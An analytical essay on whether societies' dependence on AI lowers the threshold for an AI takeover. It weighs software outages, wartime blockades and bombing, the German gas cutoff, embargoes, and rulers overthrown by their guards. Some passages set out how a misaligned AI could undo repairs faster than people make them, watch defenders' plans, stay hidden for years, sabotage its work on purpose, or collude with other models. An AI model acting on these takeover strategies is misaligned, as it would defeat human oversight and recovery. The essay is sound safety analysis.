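Maersk also had a lot of help. Banks said that Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people to work with his own technical staff of 2,000. Deloitte's account, *Delivering sustainable transformation*, mentions a team of just over 130, so either IBM supplied nearly all the others or Banks's figure was too high. He had planned to send the new Windows software to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough in stock. Instead, Maersk used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to send the files to those companies' local offices, where people copied them onto sticks.

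The length of the recovery depends on what one counts. Snabe said reinstalling the infrastructure took ten days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019), Banks said global applications took two weeks and laptops four, while Deloitte says everything it rebuilt took five weeks. On August 16, fifty days after the attack, Maersk told investors that all "recoverable" applications were running, which suggests that some were not recoverable. In 2025 Banks said the business had taken three months to recover fully.

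Estimates of the cost vary even more. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts the effect on profit at $250–300 million. Banks later said $350 million, and later still $700 million. The annual report deserves the most weight because Maersk was accountable to its investors for that figure. The reported loss was just under 1% of the year's revenue, and Maersk still shipped 3% more containers in 2017 than in 2016. Other victims fared worse. The delivery company TNT warned that some of its damage was probably permanent.

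Snabe chaired the company that best illustrates the skeptic's argument, but he did not expect the same approach to keep working. He said that once all the documents are digital and the ships sail themselves, companies will no longer be able to overcome such attacks with "human resilience".

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into its office network, apparently through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and encrypted the company's files. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), by the company's chief executive, an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on May 7, a supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

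Colonial's own staff, not the criminals, stopped the fuel, because they could not yet tell whether the attack had reached the computers that control the pipeline. This counts against one part of the lowered-threshold thesis, the expectation that people will hesitate to switch off something they badly need. Colonial's customers badly needed the pipeline, yet the company stopped it in little more than an hour. It had prepared for this by giving every employee, from Blount to the operators in the field, the authority to stop work if they thought the system was unsafe.

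Dependence showed up the next day instead, when Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom. The pipeline moves more than 100 million gallons on a typical day, so the ransom equaled about four cents per gallon of one day's fuel. In the calculation of whether to hold out, the loss from conceding was tiny beside the loss from refusing, and Blount conceded even though he knew the FBI advises against it. He told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the decryption key worked but was "not perfect" (*Senate Hearing 117-429*). The Justice Department later recovered most of the money (Fortune, 2021).

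With help from the security firm Mandiant, Colonial had some local lines running by hand within hours. Executives decided not to rely on manual operation for the rest. Many of the older workers who knew how to run the lines manually had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, and paying the ransom and restarting the computerised controls looked faster. Employees drove over 29,000 miles along the route to inspect the pipe, and took readings by hand while the control system could not provide them.

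Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of May 12, more than five days after the shutdown. But drivers had been panic buying, and most of Washington's filling stations were still out of fuel two days later. Seven of the company's finance systems stayed down until the second week of June. Blount told the Wall Street Journal that restoring everything would cost tens of millions of dollars, several times the ransom.

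### The CrowdStrike update

The CrowdStrike failure was a mistake. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that large organisations install on their computers to detect intruders. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, to help Falcon recognise a new kind of attack. The update called for 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20, a mismatch that The Hacker News (2024) identified as the most prominent of several shortcomings. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have touched. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

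The CrowdStrike outage took down over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Microsoft put this at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged disproportionately to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explained that computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use the faulty file.

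CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. For many machines that was too late, because a computer that crashes every time it starts has little chance to download a correction. Someone had to go to each of these machines, start it in a restricted mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type in a 48-digit recovery key, and some administrators had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed. Meanwhile, airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand and hospitals went back to paper.

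Many systems were running again within hours, and by July 29 about 99% of Falcon installations were online compared with before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was nearly complete in ten days. But this measures only the recovery of CrowdStrike's software, and an airline needs more than working computers to resume normal service. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the backlog, and put its losses at around $500 million. Other American airlines with the same fault recovered sooner. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

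### Cloud and AI outages

More recent failures have been shorter. On October 20, 2025, an Amazon Web Services region in Virginia failed, taking down services at thousands of other companies. According to Amazon, two automated processes that maintain the internet address of a widely used database interfered with each other and left the address blank. The automation could not repair the error, so engineers corrected it by hand. The database came back in about three hours. The system that starts new virtual computers then could not keep up with the backlog, and Amazon had no established procedure for fixing that. Full recovery took about fifteen hours.

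The AI search company Perplexity also went down, because its product ran on Amazon's computers, even though its engineers may have been able to use any AI model they liked.

On November 18, 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at once. The fault was at Cloudflare, a company used by both OpenAI and Anthropic that sits between a large share of the world's websites and their visitors and filters out malicious traffic. The outage began when a database change made a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise bots larger than the software allowed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back in under six.

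Users of AI did have fallbacks that day. Google's Gemini, which runs on Google's own network, stayed available, and a programmer who normally asked Claude for code could still write it unaided or wait. But a three-hour outage is a very mild test because waiting is a good fallback for that long. Waiting would work poorly if an outage lasted for days and customers expected an answer the same week.

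| Failure | Cause | What people did meanwhile | Main service back | Full recovery | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Malware in a tax-software update | Handled containers manually | About 13 days | 7 weeks to 3 months | $250–300m |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ransomware, then a precautionary shutdown | Ran some local lines by hand | Just over 5 days | More than a month | $4.4m ransom, mostly recovered, plus tens of millions for repairs |
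| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty security update | Used paper forms and handwritten boarding passes | Hours for many machines | About 10 days for 99% of machines | $5.4bn for the largest US companies |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Automation erased a database's address | Waited, or used another region | About 3 hours | About 15 hours | Insured losses of $38m–$581m, by one estimate |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Oversized file crashed its software | Waited, or switched AI service | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours | Unclear |

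Recovery time depended more on where the repair had to happen than on how many people were affected. Cloudflare's failure affected far more people than Maersk's but lasted a tiny fraction as long. Amazon and Cloudflare could fix the fault centrally, while CrowdStrike's customers had to visit machines one at a time and Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of them. AI services can mostly be fixed centrally too, since they run in a few data centres and an engineer can restore an earlier version for everyone at once. This supports the skeptic's case, at least for ordinary faults.

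### What made recovery possible

Every repair started from something the failure had not damaged. Maersk started from the hard drive in Lagos and its mainframes, Linux servers and stored data, none of which NotPetya had infected. But the catalogue of its backups was on an infected server. CrowdStrike's customers had an easier repair because only one file on their disks was faulty.

Recovery also required people who could keep operations going in the meantime and reach the machines. Without the failed network, a dockworker can still move a container with a crane and a written list, and a technician can still carry a USB stick into an airport. Colonial Pipeline had fewer such people than it wanted, which was part of the reason it paid a ransom.

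Recovery relied on other organisations that were still working. Maersk borrowed people and networks from companies that could spare them, and cloud engineers from firms that NotPetya had missed. Banks credited the company's openness about the attack for much of this help. Mandiant and several government departments assisted Colonial. None of the five failures disabled more than a modest share of the economy, so other organisations were always able to help.

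Recovery was also easier because the fault didn't change after people found it. Once technicians knew which CrowdStrike file to delete, the same fix worked on about eight million machines.

People are still needed to recover from software failures, despite automation. Courtney Nash runs the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, a talk at a USENIX conference for reliability engineers, Nash (2024) described a keyword search that found 459 reports mentioning automation, of which she kept 189 after reading and coding them. In 75% of the incidents, people had to step in to resolve the problem. Automation sometimes detected the fault or helped with the repair, but it also contributed to incidents and made them harder to fix.

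The 75% figure is surely higher than the share for all faults, because companies seldom write a public report about a fault that their software quietly corrected. The finding covers the failures that automation did not quietly fix, which are the relevant ones here. A skeptic can fairly conclude that people still effectively controlled the repair of large systems in these years. A defender of the thesis can reply that recovery depended on that control, and that the control will last only as long as people keep doing the repairs. Nash quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed in 1983 that repairing an automated system is likely to take more knowledge than running it.

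### A fault is not an opponent

These five cases measure how fast people recover from a failure when no opponent wants the recovery to fail. A takeover attempt would add such an opponent. DarkSide announced that its goal was to make money and not to cause problems for society. The Russian officers behind NotPetya were targeting Ukraine and had no evident interest in whether a Danish shipping company recovered. The other three failures were accidents.

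The skeptic can answer part of this, because the damage was severe even though the attackers' aims were limited. NotPetya ruined 49,000 of Maersk's computers, and an attacker set on harming Maersk could hardly have ruined them more thoroughly. So the record includes a case of sudden, near-total destruction inside one large company, which survived at a cost of about 1% of a year's revenue. The attackers could stop Maersk from working, but destroying its computers gave them no control over what it did.

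What the record leaves out is an opponent that reacts. A little arithmetic shows why this is such a large gap. Suppose that repairers restore r machines a day, and that an opponent retakes a share s of the restored machines each day. The number in working order, R, stops growing when each day's repairs only make up for that day's losses, which happens when r = s × R. So however long the repairers work, they can never get past

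R = r ÷ s

Maersk rebuilt about 49,000 laptops in four weeks, or 1,750 a day on average. If an opponent had retaken 5% of the restored machines each day, the number of restored laptops would have levelled off at 1,750 ÷ 0.05 = 35,000, leaving 14,000 out of action indefinitely. Maersk could have finished only if the opponent retook less than 1,750 ÷ 49,000, or about 3.6%, of the restored machines a day. A repair that takes 28 days after a fault may therefore never end if an opponent can undo one twenty-eighth of it daily, and an opponent could block a slower repair by undoing an even smaller share each day.

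In practice, Maersk kept s close to zero. It shut down the network, designed a hardened version of Windows and rebuilt from that. Deloitte reverse-engineered the malware and advised on how to stop it from re-infecting the new machines, according to Deloitte's *UK Impact Report*. This is the skeptic's best reply to the arithmetic, because a machine that is not connected to anything is hard to retake, even for a clever opponent.

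Maersk's defenders needed three days to fully understand the NotPetya malware, and they had that time because it did not change while they studied it. Human attackers already adapt to the defenders' response. American security agencies warned in 2023 that members of the hacking group Scattered Spider often joined their victims' conference calls about the repair to learn how the defenders were looking for them. An AI system that handled a company's messages could follow the defenders' plans without joining the call.

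Cloudflare's outage shows how much an intermittent fault can confuse engineers, even when no one is trying to mislead them. Its systems produced a new copy of the bot file every five minutes, and at first only some of the copies were bad, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected a large attack and spent part of the outage investigating one.

Clean copies are also harder to come by when the problem is a misaligned AI model. Idaho National Laboratory warns that backups are less useful if a company made them after an intruder had changed the system. A company can restore yesterday's version of a model in minutes, but if the model acquired its goals in training, yesterday's version has them too. The company would need an older or different model that it had reason to trust, and it would have to check any code the misaligned model had written. Central repair makes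 restoring a version quick, as the skeptic points out, but that does not help much unless the company knows which version is safe.

All five failures were obvious because screens went black, a ransom note appeared, or millions of users complained at once. The recovery times in the table start from that moment, so they leave out any earlier period when something was wrong and nobody knew. NotPetya's backdoor was on Maersk's server for five days before the attack, and nobody at Maersk noticed. In Christiano's scenarios, the hidden period could last for years. Good fallbacks would not shorten that period, though they speed up recovery once the problem is discovered.

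Another worry is that the people repairing a failed system will themselves depend on it. Skeptics can partly answer this with Facebook's outage in October 2021, when a maintenance error disconnected the company's data centres from the internet and disabled the internal tools that engineers normally used to fix such problems. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down, and the company was back online in about six hours. Losing their tools made the repair harder, but the engineers could still do it because they understood the network and could get to the equipment.

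AI could remove that understanding as well as the tools. Cloud companies now sell AI agents that investigate outages and recommend repairs; Amazon previewed one about six weeks after its Virginia region failed. As these agents improve, the 75% in Nash's data should fall. On most days this will be an improvement, but the people called in for the worst outages will have less practice. If the agents run on the same model as the system that failed, their repair advice may have the same fault.

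Past recoveries don't show where outside help would come from if AI systems failed together across the whole economy. Maersk could borrow Microsoft's, IBM's and Deloitte's networks because NotPetya had left those networks working. In an economy-wide AI failure, all four companies would need help in the same week and would be seeking engineers from one another.

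## How have societies fared when an opponent cut off something they depended on?

Governments have often used blockades, bombing campaigns and embargoes to try to cripple an enemy by cutting off something it seemed unable to do without, and the results have often disappointed them. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis can draw more support from this record than from any software outage, because here an intelligent opponent chose the target, watched the recovery and tried to prevent it.

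### Why Britain did not starve

The economist Mancur Olson set out to explain these disappointments in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), which follows Britain's food supply through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. Britain relied on foreign trade more than any other country, and its enemies knew this, yet it had no famine in any of the three conflicts.

Olson thought that only particular uses of a good can be essential, so war planners are mistaken when they divide goods into essentials and luxuries and count food as essential, as they tend to do. Some wheat keeps people alive, but some goes into cakes, and much grain feeds animals whose meat contains far fewer calories than the grain did. When supply falls, people give up the least valuable uses first, such as cake, so they can lose the first shipload and still have enough to survive. When losses are small, losing a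 million pounds' worth of food does no more harm than losing a million pounds' worth of anything else. Meanwhile, high prices or government orders move land and labour into growing more food.

Britain still grew most of its own grain during the Napoleonic Wars, and Napoleon even let merchants ship wheat there after the bad harvest of 1809, hoping to drain the country of gold. The German submarine campaign of 1917 was far more dangerous to Britain. In April, the worst month, about a quarter of the ocean-going ships that left British ports failed to return. The government organised convoys, had farmers plough up grassland, and made millers turn more of each grain into flour.

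The main figures for the Second World War come from a column about Olson on VoxEU, a website where economists discuss research. Before the war, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, butter, cheese, sugar and fats, and nearly two-thirds of its calories overall. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months. Home production made up only part of the loss, but calories per person stayed roughly constant, and after a dip at the end of 1939 food stocks never fell below their pre-war level. The government rationed the more luxurious foods but left bread and potatoes unrationed throughout the war.

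Olson expected substitution to work mainly in rich economies, where any commodity has many inessential uses, and when the enemy stops only part of the supply. Some countries that began the war closer to self-sufficiency than Britain struggled to feed their people, because they were poorer or their markets worked less well.

The argument applies fairly easily to AI. A country that lost half its AI capacity could stop generating advertisements and keep what remained for hospitals and the power grid. But someone would have to control how the remaining capacity was used. Britain's Ministry of Food controlled the food once it had landed, whereas misaligned AI systems might decide for themselves what they were used for.

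### Bombing the bottlenecks

Allied air planners in the Second World War hoped to find a few industries whose loss would stop the whole German war economy. This assumes that production requires fixed quantities of every input, so that a factory missing one makes nothing. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) examined German company records and questioned surviving officials to see what the bombing had achieved.

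In 1943, American bombers tried to cut off Germany's supply of ball bearings, which almost every machine with moving parts used. About half of the supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The bombers struck on August 17, and the next month Schweinfurt produced 35% of its previous output. They struck again on October 14 and lost 62 of 228 aircraft. The air force could not sustain that rate of loss, so it did not attack the town again for four months. The Germans used the time to disperse production, draw on stocks and redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had a measurable effect on essential war production.

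German aircraft factories recovered too. The Allies bombed every one they knew of in early 1944, but the German air force still accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, up from 15,596 in 1942. The factories had a lot of spare capacity, and their machine tools often survived when the buildings were destroyed.

Oil was different because Germany got most of its remaining fuel, and all its aviation gasoline, from a small number of huge plants that made it from coal and were hard to disperse. The plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons a month when the first raids came in May 1944. The main attacks began after the Normandy landings in June, and by September output had fallen to 17,000 tons. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, rebuilding and dispersal. They repaired the plants quickly, but the Allies kept bombing them. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again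 ten days after the first raid, and after one later raid it restarted in two. But the Allies attacked it 22 times, and it averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Leuna is a real example of the repair arithmetic given earlier, in which output never recovers if an opponent undoes the repairs quickly enough.

The oil plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, which farmers needed for fertiliser and the army for explosives. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000. At first Germany did what Olson would have predicted and cut the less important use, giving farmers less to protect the supply for explosives. By the end of 1944 there was little left to take from the farmers, so this substitution no longer worked, and munitions factories were stretching the explosive in shells with rock salt.

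The survey judged the attack on transport to be the decisive blow to the economy. Weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Coal made up about 40% of rail traffic and powered nearly everything else, including the locomotives. Most other substitution also depends on transport, since a dispersed factory needs its parts delivered and a town short of coal needs it brought from elsewhere. Losing AI systems that choose suppliers, route deliveries and schedule repairs would be more like losing the railways than losing ball bearings, because those tasks are also needed to arrange substitutes.

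The Allies mostly left Germany's electricity grid alone, partly because they believed Germany could switch power from one region to another. The survey found that this was wrong. German officials knew the grid was precarious and worried, in secret minutes, that the enemy would notice. Destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40% of the country's generating capacity. Germany was therefore resilient partly because its enemies didn't know how vulnerable the grid was, and such ignorance would be a poor defence against an AI system that helped run the grid.

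Even the successful attacks did not give the Allies control of Germany. People lost faith in their leaders, but most kept working, and the regime lasted until armies occupied the country. Still, the fuel shortage made those armies' job easier. In early 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks at the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, and Soviet forces overran them because the tanks had no gasoline. A cut-off may not transfer power by itself, but it can reduce how much force an attacker needs, which is very close to the lowered-threshold thesis. The skeptic's best cases are those where the supplier had no army ready to use the advantage.

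### Germany loses its Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55% of its natural gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship, as Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) recount in *The Power of Substitution*. Russia had also weakened Germany's fallback in 2021, when its gas monopoly, Gazprom, kept Germany's largest storage site almost empty and held back nearly a fifth of normal pipeline deliveries to Europe, which few people noticed.

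On March 7, Bachmann and colleagues published *What If?*, which estimated that a sudden cut-off would leave output 1–3% lower in the first year than it would be without one. Studies paid for by trade unions and business groups predicted losses of 6–12%, and the German central bank, which had no such sponsor, estimated about 5%. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

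#### What the forecasters disagreed about

The dispute came down to how easily the economy could replace gas with other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, production follows a fixed recipe. The higher it is, the easier the replacement. In the simplest version of the model, output as a share of normal, Y, depends on the share of the usual gas that is still available, g:

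Y = (α × g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the importance of gas in production. Bachmann and colleagues set it at 1% because Germany spent about 1% of its income on gas. The table shows the fall in output that the formula gives for two sizes of gas loss.

| Gas lost | σ = 0 (fixed recipe) | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 41% | 41% | 25% | 8% | 0.5% |

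The optimists' main point, shown in the first row, was that even a tiny amount of substitution turns a catastrophe into an ordinary recession. Factory managers tended to miss this because they knew their own furnaces could not run without gas. But a country that cannot make glass without gas can still import glass, so its economy is more flexible than any one factory.

The second row uses the amount of gas Germany actually lost and assumes Germany replaced none of it. With σ at 0.05, output falls by a quarter. The model is too simple to take that number literally, but its results are consistent with Olson's claim that partial losses are much easier to absorb than large ones. If σ is below 1 and the gas disappears completely, output in the model falls to zero.

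Bachmann and colleagues also used a richer model with 30 industries in 40 countries, and a shortcut for checking it. The shortcut says that the loss depends on how much of its income a country spends on gas and how much that share rises in a shortage. For a 30% fall in gas imports, with the share rising from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is roughly

1.2% × 0.36 + ½ × 3.6% × 0.36 ≈ 1%

where 0.36 is the size of the fall in logarithms. The share did in fact rise about fourfold.

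Geerolf argued in *The "Baqaee-Farhi approach" and a Russian gas embargo* that these methods were strongly biased towards finding small effects. The economist James Hamilton raised a related problem in his comments on the later paper by Moll and colleagues. The simple model assumes that all workers and machines stay busy, which nearly rules out a recession, because many of them are idle in one. Moll and colleagues conceded that the biggest gap in the original work was probably its omission of falls in consumer spending.

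#### What happened

Russia cut flows through Nord Stream 1, its main gas pipeline to Germany, to 40% of capacity in June 2022, then to 20%, and stopped them at the end of August. From July to the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from elsewhere replaced 33 percentage points of that. Consumption fell by 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. The extra imports and the savings together exceeded the loss, and Germany put the surplus into storage.

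Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by nearly 20%, but the rest of industry hardly slowed. Germany's economy grew by almost 2% over 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

Growth figures alone do not measure the cost of the crisis, because the economy might have grown faster without it. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, compared actual output with forecasts made before the invasion and found a loss of 4.3% after a year, more than in the first year of the pandemic. Real wages were 3.4% below forecast, and in 2022 they fell by more than in any year since 1950. This method counts every effect of the war as a cost of the energy crisis, so it probably overstates the effect of the gas cutoff alone. Krebs had also written one of the 12% forecasts, while Moll and Schularick had helped write the 1–3% one, so each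 side was assessing its own forecast. The true figure may well lie between the two sides' estimates. Even the higher estimate amounts to a painful recession in a country whose government remained fully in charge.

Trade helped the adjustment most. Norway supplied nearly half of the extra gas, and much of the rest arrived as liquefied gas at Dutch, Belgian and French ports. BASF cut ammonia production in Germany and imported ammonia instead, including from its own plant in the United States. Europe got many of its gas cargoes by outbidding other buyers, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had blackouts that year partly because they could not afford the gas. Prices also helped, because Germany gave households and firms a payment based on their past use rather than capping the price of gas, so they still saved the full price of each unit they did not use.

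Luck mattered less than many people thought. Moll and colleagues calculated that mild weather explained less than 13% of the fall in gas use in 2022, and a drought and trouble at French nuclear plants made things worse. They also estimated that Germany could have coped if Russian gas had stopped in April, ending the winter with its stores 25% full instead of 65%. But Russia chose its timing badly. Germans use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, and Russia cut the supply in steps, starting in June. Stopping all of it in December without warning would have done the most damage.

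Russia's gas gave it more influence while the gas was still flowing than after it stopped. The German government declined to ban Russian gas, European governments were reluctant to tell companies not to pay for it in roubles, and many observers thought that fear of a cut-off had softened Germany's support for Ukraine. Part of that fear came from executives who advised the government on how badly it needed the gas, and whose own companies had bet on it. In January 2023, in the middle of the first winter without Russian gas, Germany agreed to send Ukraine battle tanks.

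### Can a cut-off win concessions?

The 1973 oil embargo was more successful than Russia's cut-off. That October, Arab producers reduced output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, among others, because of their support for Israel. The producers wanted Israel to leave the land it had occupied in 1967. Oil companies rerouted tankers, so shortages in the embargoed countries were not much worse than elsewhere, but the world price roughly quadrupled. The American economy shrank by 2.5% and West Germany's by 0.9% in 1975, according to Moll and colleagues. Oil then made up about twice as large a share of spending as gas does now. Hamilton adds that drivers had few ways to quickly use less oil, so they cut other spending, particularly on new cars.

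The oil producers' political gains were mostly statements. The European Community issued a declaration closer to the Arab position in November 1973, and Japan soon followed. The United States pressed Israel to pull back from the Suez Canal. When the producers ended the embargo against the United States in March 1974, Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967.

China did better in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of cars, wind turbines and missiles. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. By May, Ford had closed a Chicago factory for a week because it could not get magnets. In June, American negotiators agreed to lift some recent US restrictions, including those on chip-design software.

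On October 9 China announced far broader controls, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later the two governments made a deal under which China paused the October controls for a year. In return, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the United States suspended port measures aimed at Chinese shipping and a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the suspension of the ownership rule as a direct exchange for the delay in China's controls. Washington also dropped the threatened tariff, as Fortune (2025) reported, and reduced an existing one.

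So a cut-off can win concessions from the most powerful country in the world, even when the supplier has done little more than threaten the harshest restrictions. But the concessions were small compared with control of a government. Washington agreed to suspend the ownership rule, which was less than six weeks old. China gave something up too, because it needed access to American technology and customers. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months while the two sides negotiated. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported a similar two-month extension for gallium, germanium and antimony, with the ban on sales to American military users still in place.

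The United States is also trying to reduce its dependence. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and China can use its leverage in the meantime.

The long list of failed embargoes makes dependence look safer than it is, because a target that expects to lose a great deal may give in to the threat alone, leaving no embargo for historians to study. Daniel Drezner made this argument about sanctions in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), and found that threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions. For example, a study that began when the gas stopped could easily miss Germany's caution in the spring of 2022.

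### Rulers who lost power to their own guards

In none of these cases did a supplier end up governing its customer. That has happened to rulers who depended on others for soldiers.

Rome's Praetorian Guard protected the emperor and was for a long time the only large body of troops near the capital. In 41 CE its officers helped murder Caligula, and the guardsmen made his uncle Claudius emperor. In 193 they killed the emperor Pertinax and, according to the historian Cassius Dio, auctioned the throne to the highest bidder, the senator Didius Julianus. Julianus ruled for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, dismissed the whole Guard and replaced it with his own men. Although the Guard could remove an emperor, it could not govern the empire itself because the legions were much stronger.

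The Mamluks of Egypt went further than Anthropic, which had gone to court when the Pentagon set about replacing Claude. Facing replacement, they used the military force that had made them valuable against their own sultan. They were enslaved soldiers, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, sold as boys to owners who converted them to Islam and trained them. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large force of them in the 1240s because he distrusted his other troops. He died in 1249 during a French crusade, which the Mamluks did much to defeat. His heir, Turanshah, then began giving their positions to his own followers. The Mamluks killed him in May 1250, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

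The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, took over Bengal in stages. In 1757 it defeated the nawab, Bengal's ruler, at Plassey, after conspiring with his bankers and with one of his generals, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside. It then made Mir Jafar nawab. He owed the Company enormous sums and relied on its soldiers to keep him in power. His successor, Mir Qasim, gave the Company the revenue of three districts to pay for those soldiers, then tried to build an independent army, but the Company defeated him. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom the Company had also defeated, granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and its neighbours. Bengal still had a nawab long after the Company began to govern it. Each step made the next easier, because paying for protection took revenue away from the nawab, who could then afford fewer troops of his own and needed more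 protection.

### Does the distinction hold?

These cases suggest that societies that depend on others for goods rarely come under their rule, but those that depend on others for armed force or tax collection can. Three famous disasters are weak evidence, however, because people remember guards who killed a king more readily than guards who served one loyally for decades, so the table adds some less dramatic cases.

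| Supplier | What rulers needed it for | Other armed force available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetorian Guard, Rome | Protection in the capital | The frontier legions | Made and killed emperors but did not rule |
| Mamluks, Egypt | The best troops in the army | Little that could match them | Took the throne |
| East India Company, Bengal | Soldiers, then tax collection | The nawab's shrinking army | Took over the government |
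| Francesco Sforza, Milan | A hired army | Mostly city militia | Starved the city into surrender in 1450 and became duke |
| Hired captains, Venice | War on land | A navy and rival captains | The republic kept control |
| Tax farmers, France | Collecting a large share of royal taxes | The royal army | Grew rich but never ruled |

The French tax farmers were private financiers who collected taxes for the king and kept the surplus. They did this for most of the eighteenth century without gaining power over the state, and in 1794 the revolutionary government guillotined 28 of them. Relying on others to collect revenue seems dangerous for a ruler mainly when the collector also has an army, as the East India Company did. Venice and Milan both hired mercenaries, but Venice had other forces to set against a disloyal captain. These rulers most needed an armed force that the supplier did not control.

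Takeover is far from automatic even when a government depends on a group that could overthrow it. Almost every modern government depends on an army that probably could, and most armies do not try in a given year. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counted 457 attempts, about half of them successful. Coups have removed far more governments than gas companies have, but attempts are rare relative to the thousands of years of government, added up across countries, in which a coup was possible.

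There are also exceptions on the other side, so the distinction between goods and coercion is a strong tendency at most. Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion, ran out of money in the Depression and could not pay its debts without British help. Nobody used force, but in 1933 its legislature voted to suspend self-government, and officials appointed from London ran the country until 1949.

How well Olson's argument applies to AI depends on what the AI does. It applies to a company that uses AI to write reports, which is in roughly the position of a German factory using Russian gas. A state that hands its policing or armed forces to AI would be closer to the position of al-Salih Ayyub. Many uses fall between the two. For example, an AI system that decides which tax returns to audit or whom the police should investigate has no weapons itself but helps direct people who have them.

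A misaligned AI system also differs from a supply of goods because it would be both the service and the opponent. It might do the work badly on purpose, or help choose its own replacement. Russian gas, by contrast, heated German homes equally well whatever the Kremlin wanted, and Germany could use all of it while looking for alternatives. In this respect, even an AI system that only handles freight is more like the Mamluks than like Russian gas.

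The Mamluks had ambitions that everyone understood. Their rivals could bribe them and play one faction off against another, and Mamluk sultans spent much of the next 267 years overthrowing each other. AI systems might be easier or harder to divide, depending partly on how alike they are. Severus could dismiss the Praetorians because his legions came from the Danube and owed them nothing. A government that tried to use one company's AI against another's would need the two systems to be just as independent of each other.

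## Does having many AI providers prevent a takeover through dependence?

Several rival companies in the United States and China now sell advanced AI. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis think this rivalry could give a modern government a substitute to turn to, as the Danube legions gave Severus. If hospitals, banks and police forces run on models from different providers, one misaligned model controls only some of them. Another provider's model can take over its work, as OpenAI's did at the Pentagon, so the substitution time τ stays short. Models that still serve their users can also help expose the misaligned one and defend the systems it attacks.

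A society could then depend heavily on AI without depending much on any single model, much as a town with five bakeries depends on bread but not on a particular baker. This works only if the models don't share a flaw that makes them fail together (correlated failure) and don't agree to act together (collusion). Most of the dispute is about those two possibilities.

### How concentrated is the use of AI?

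Estimates of how chatbot use is divided among providers vary widely. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority, though it still had more than a billion monthly users. Figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, published in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), put ChatGPT at 46.4%, Google's Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%, with no other chatbot above 5%. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of sessions on six leading chatbots in September at more than 81%.

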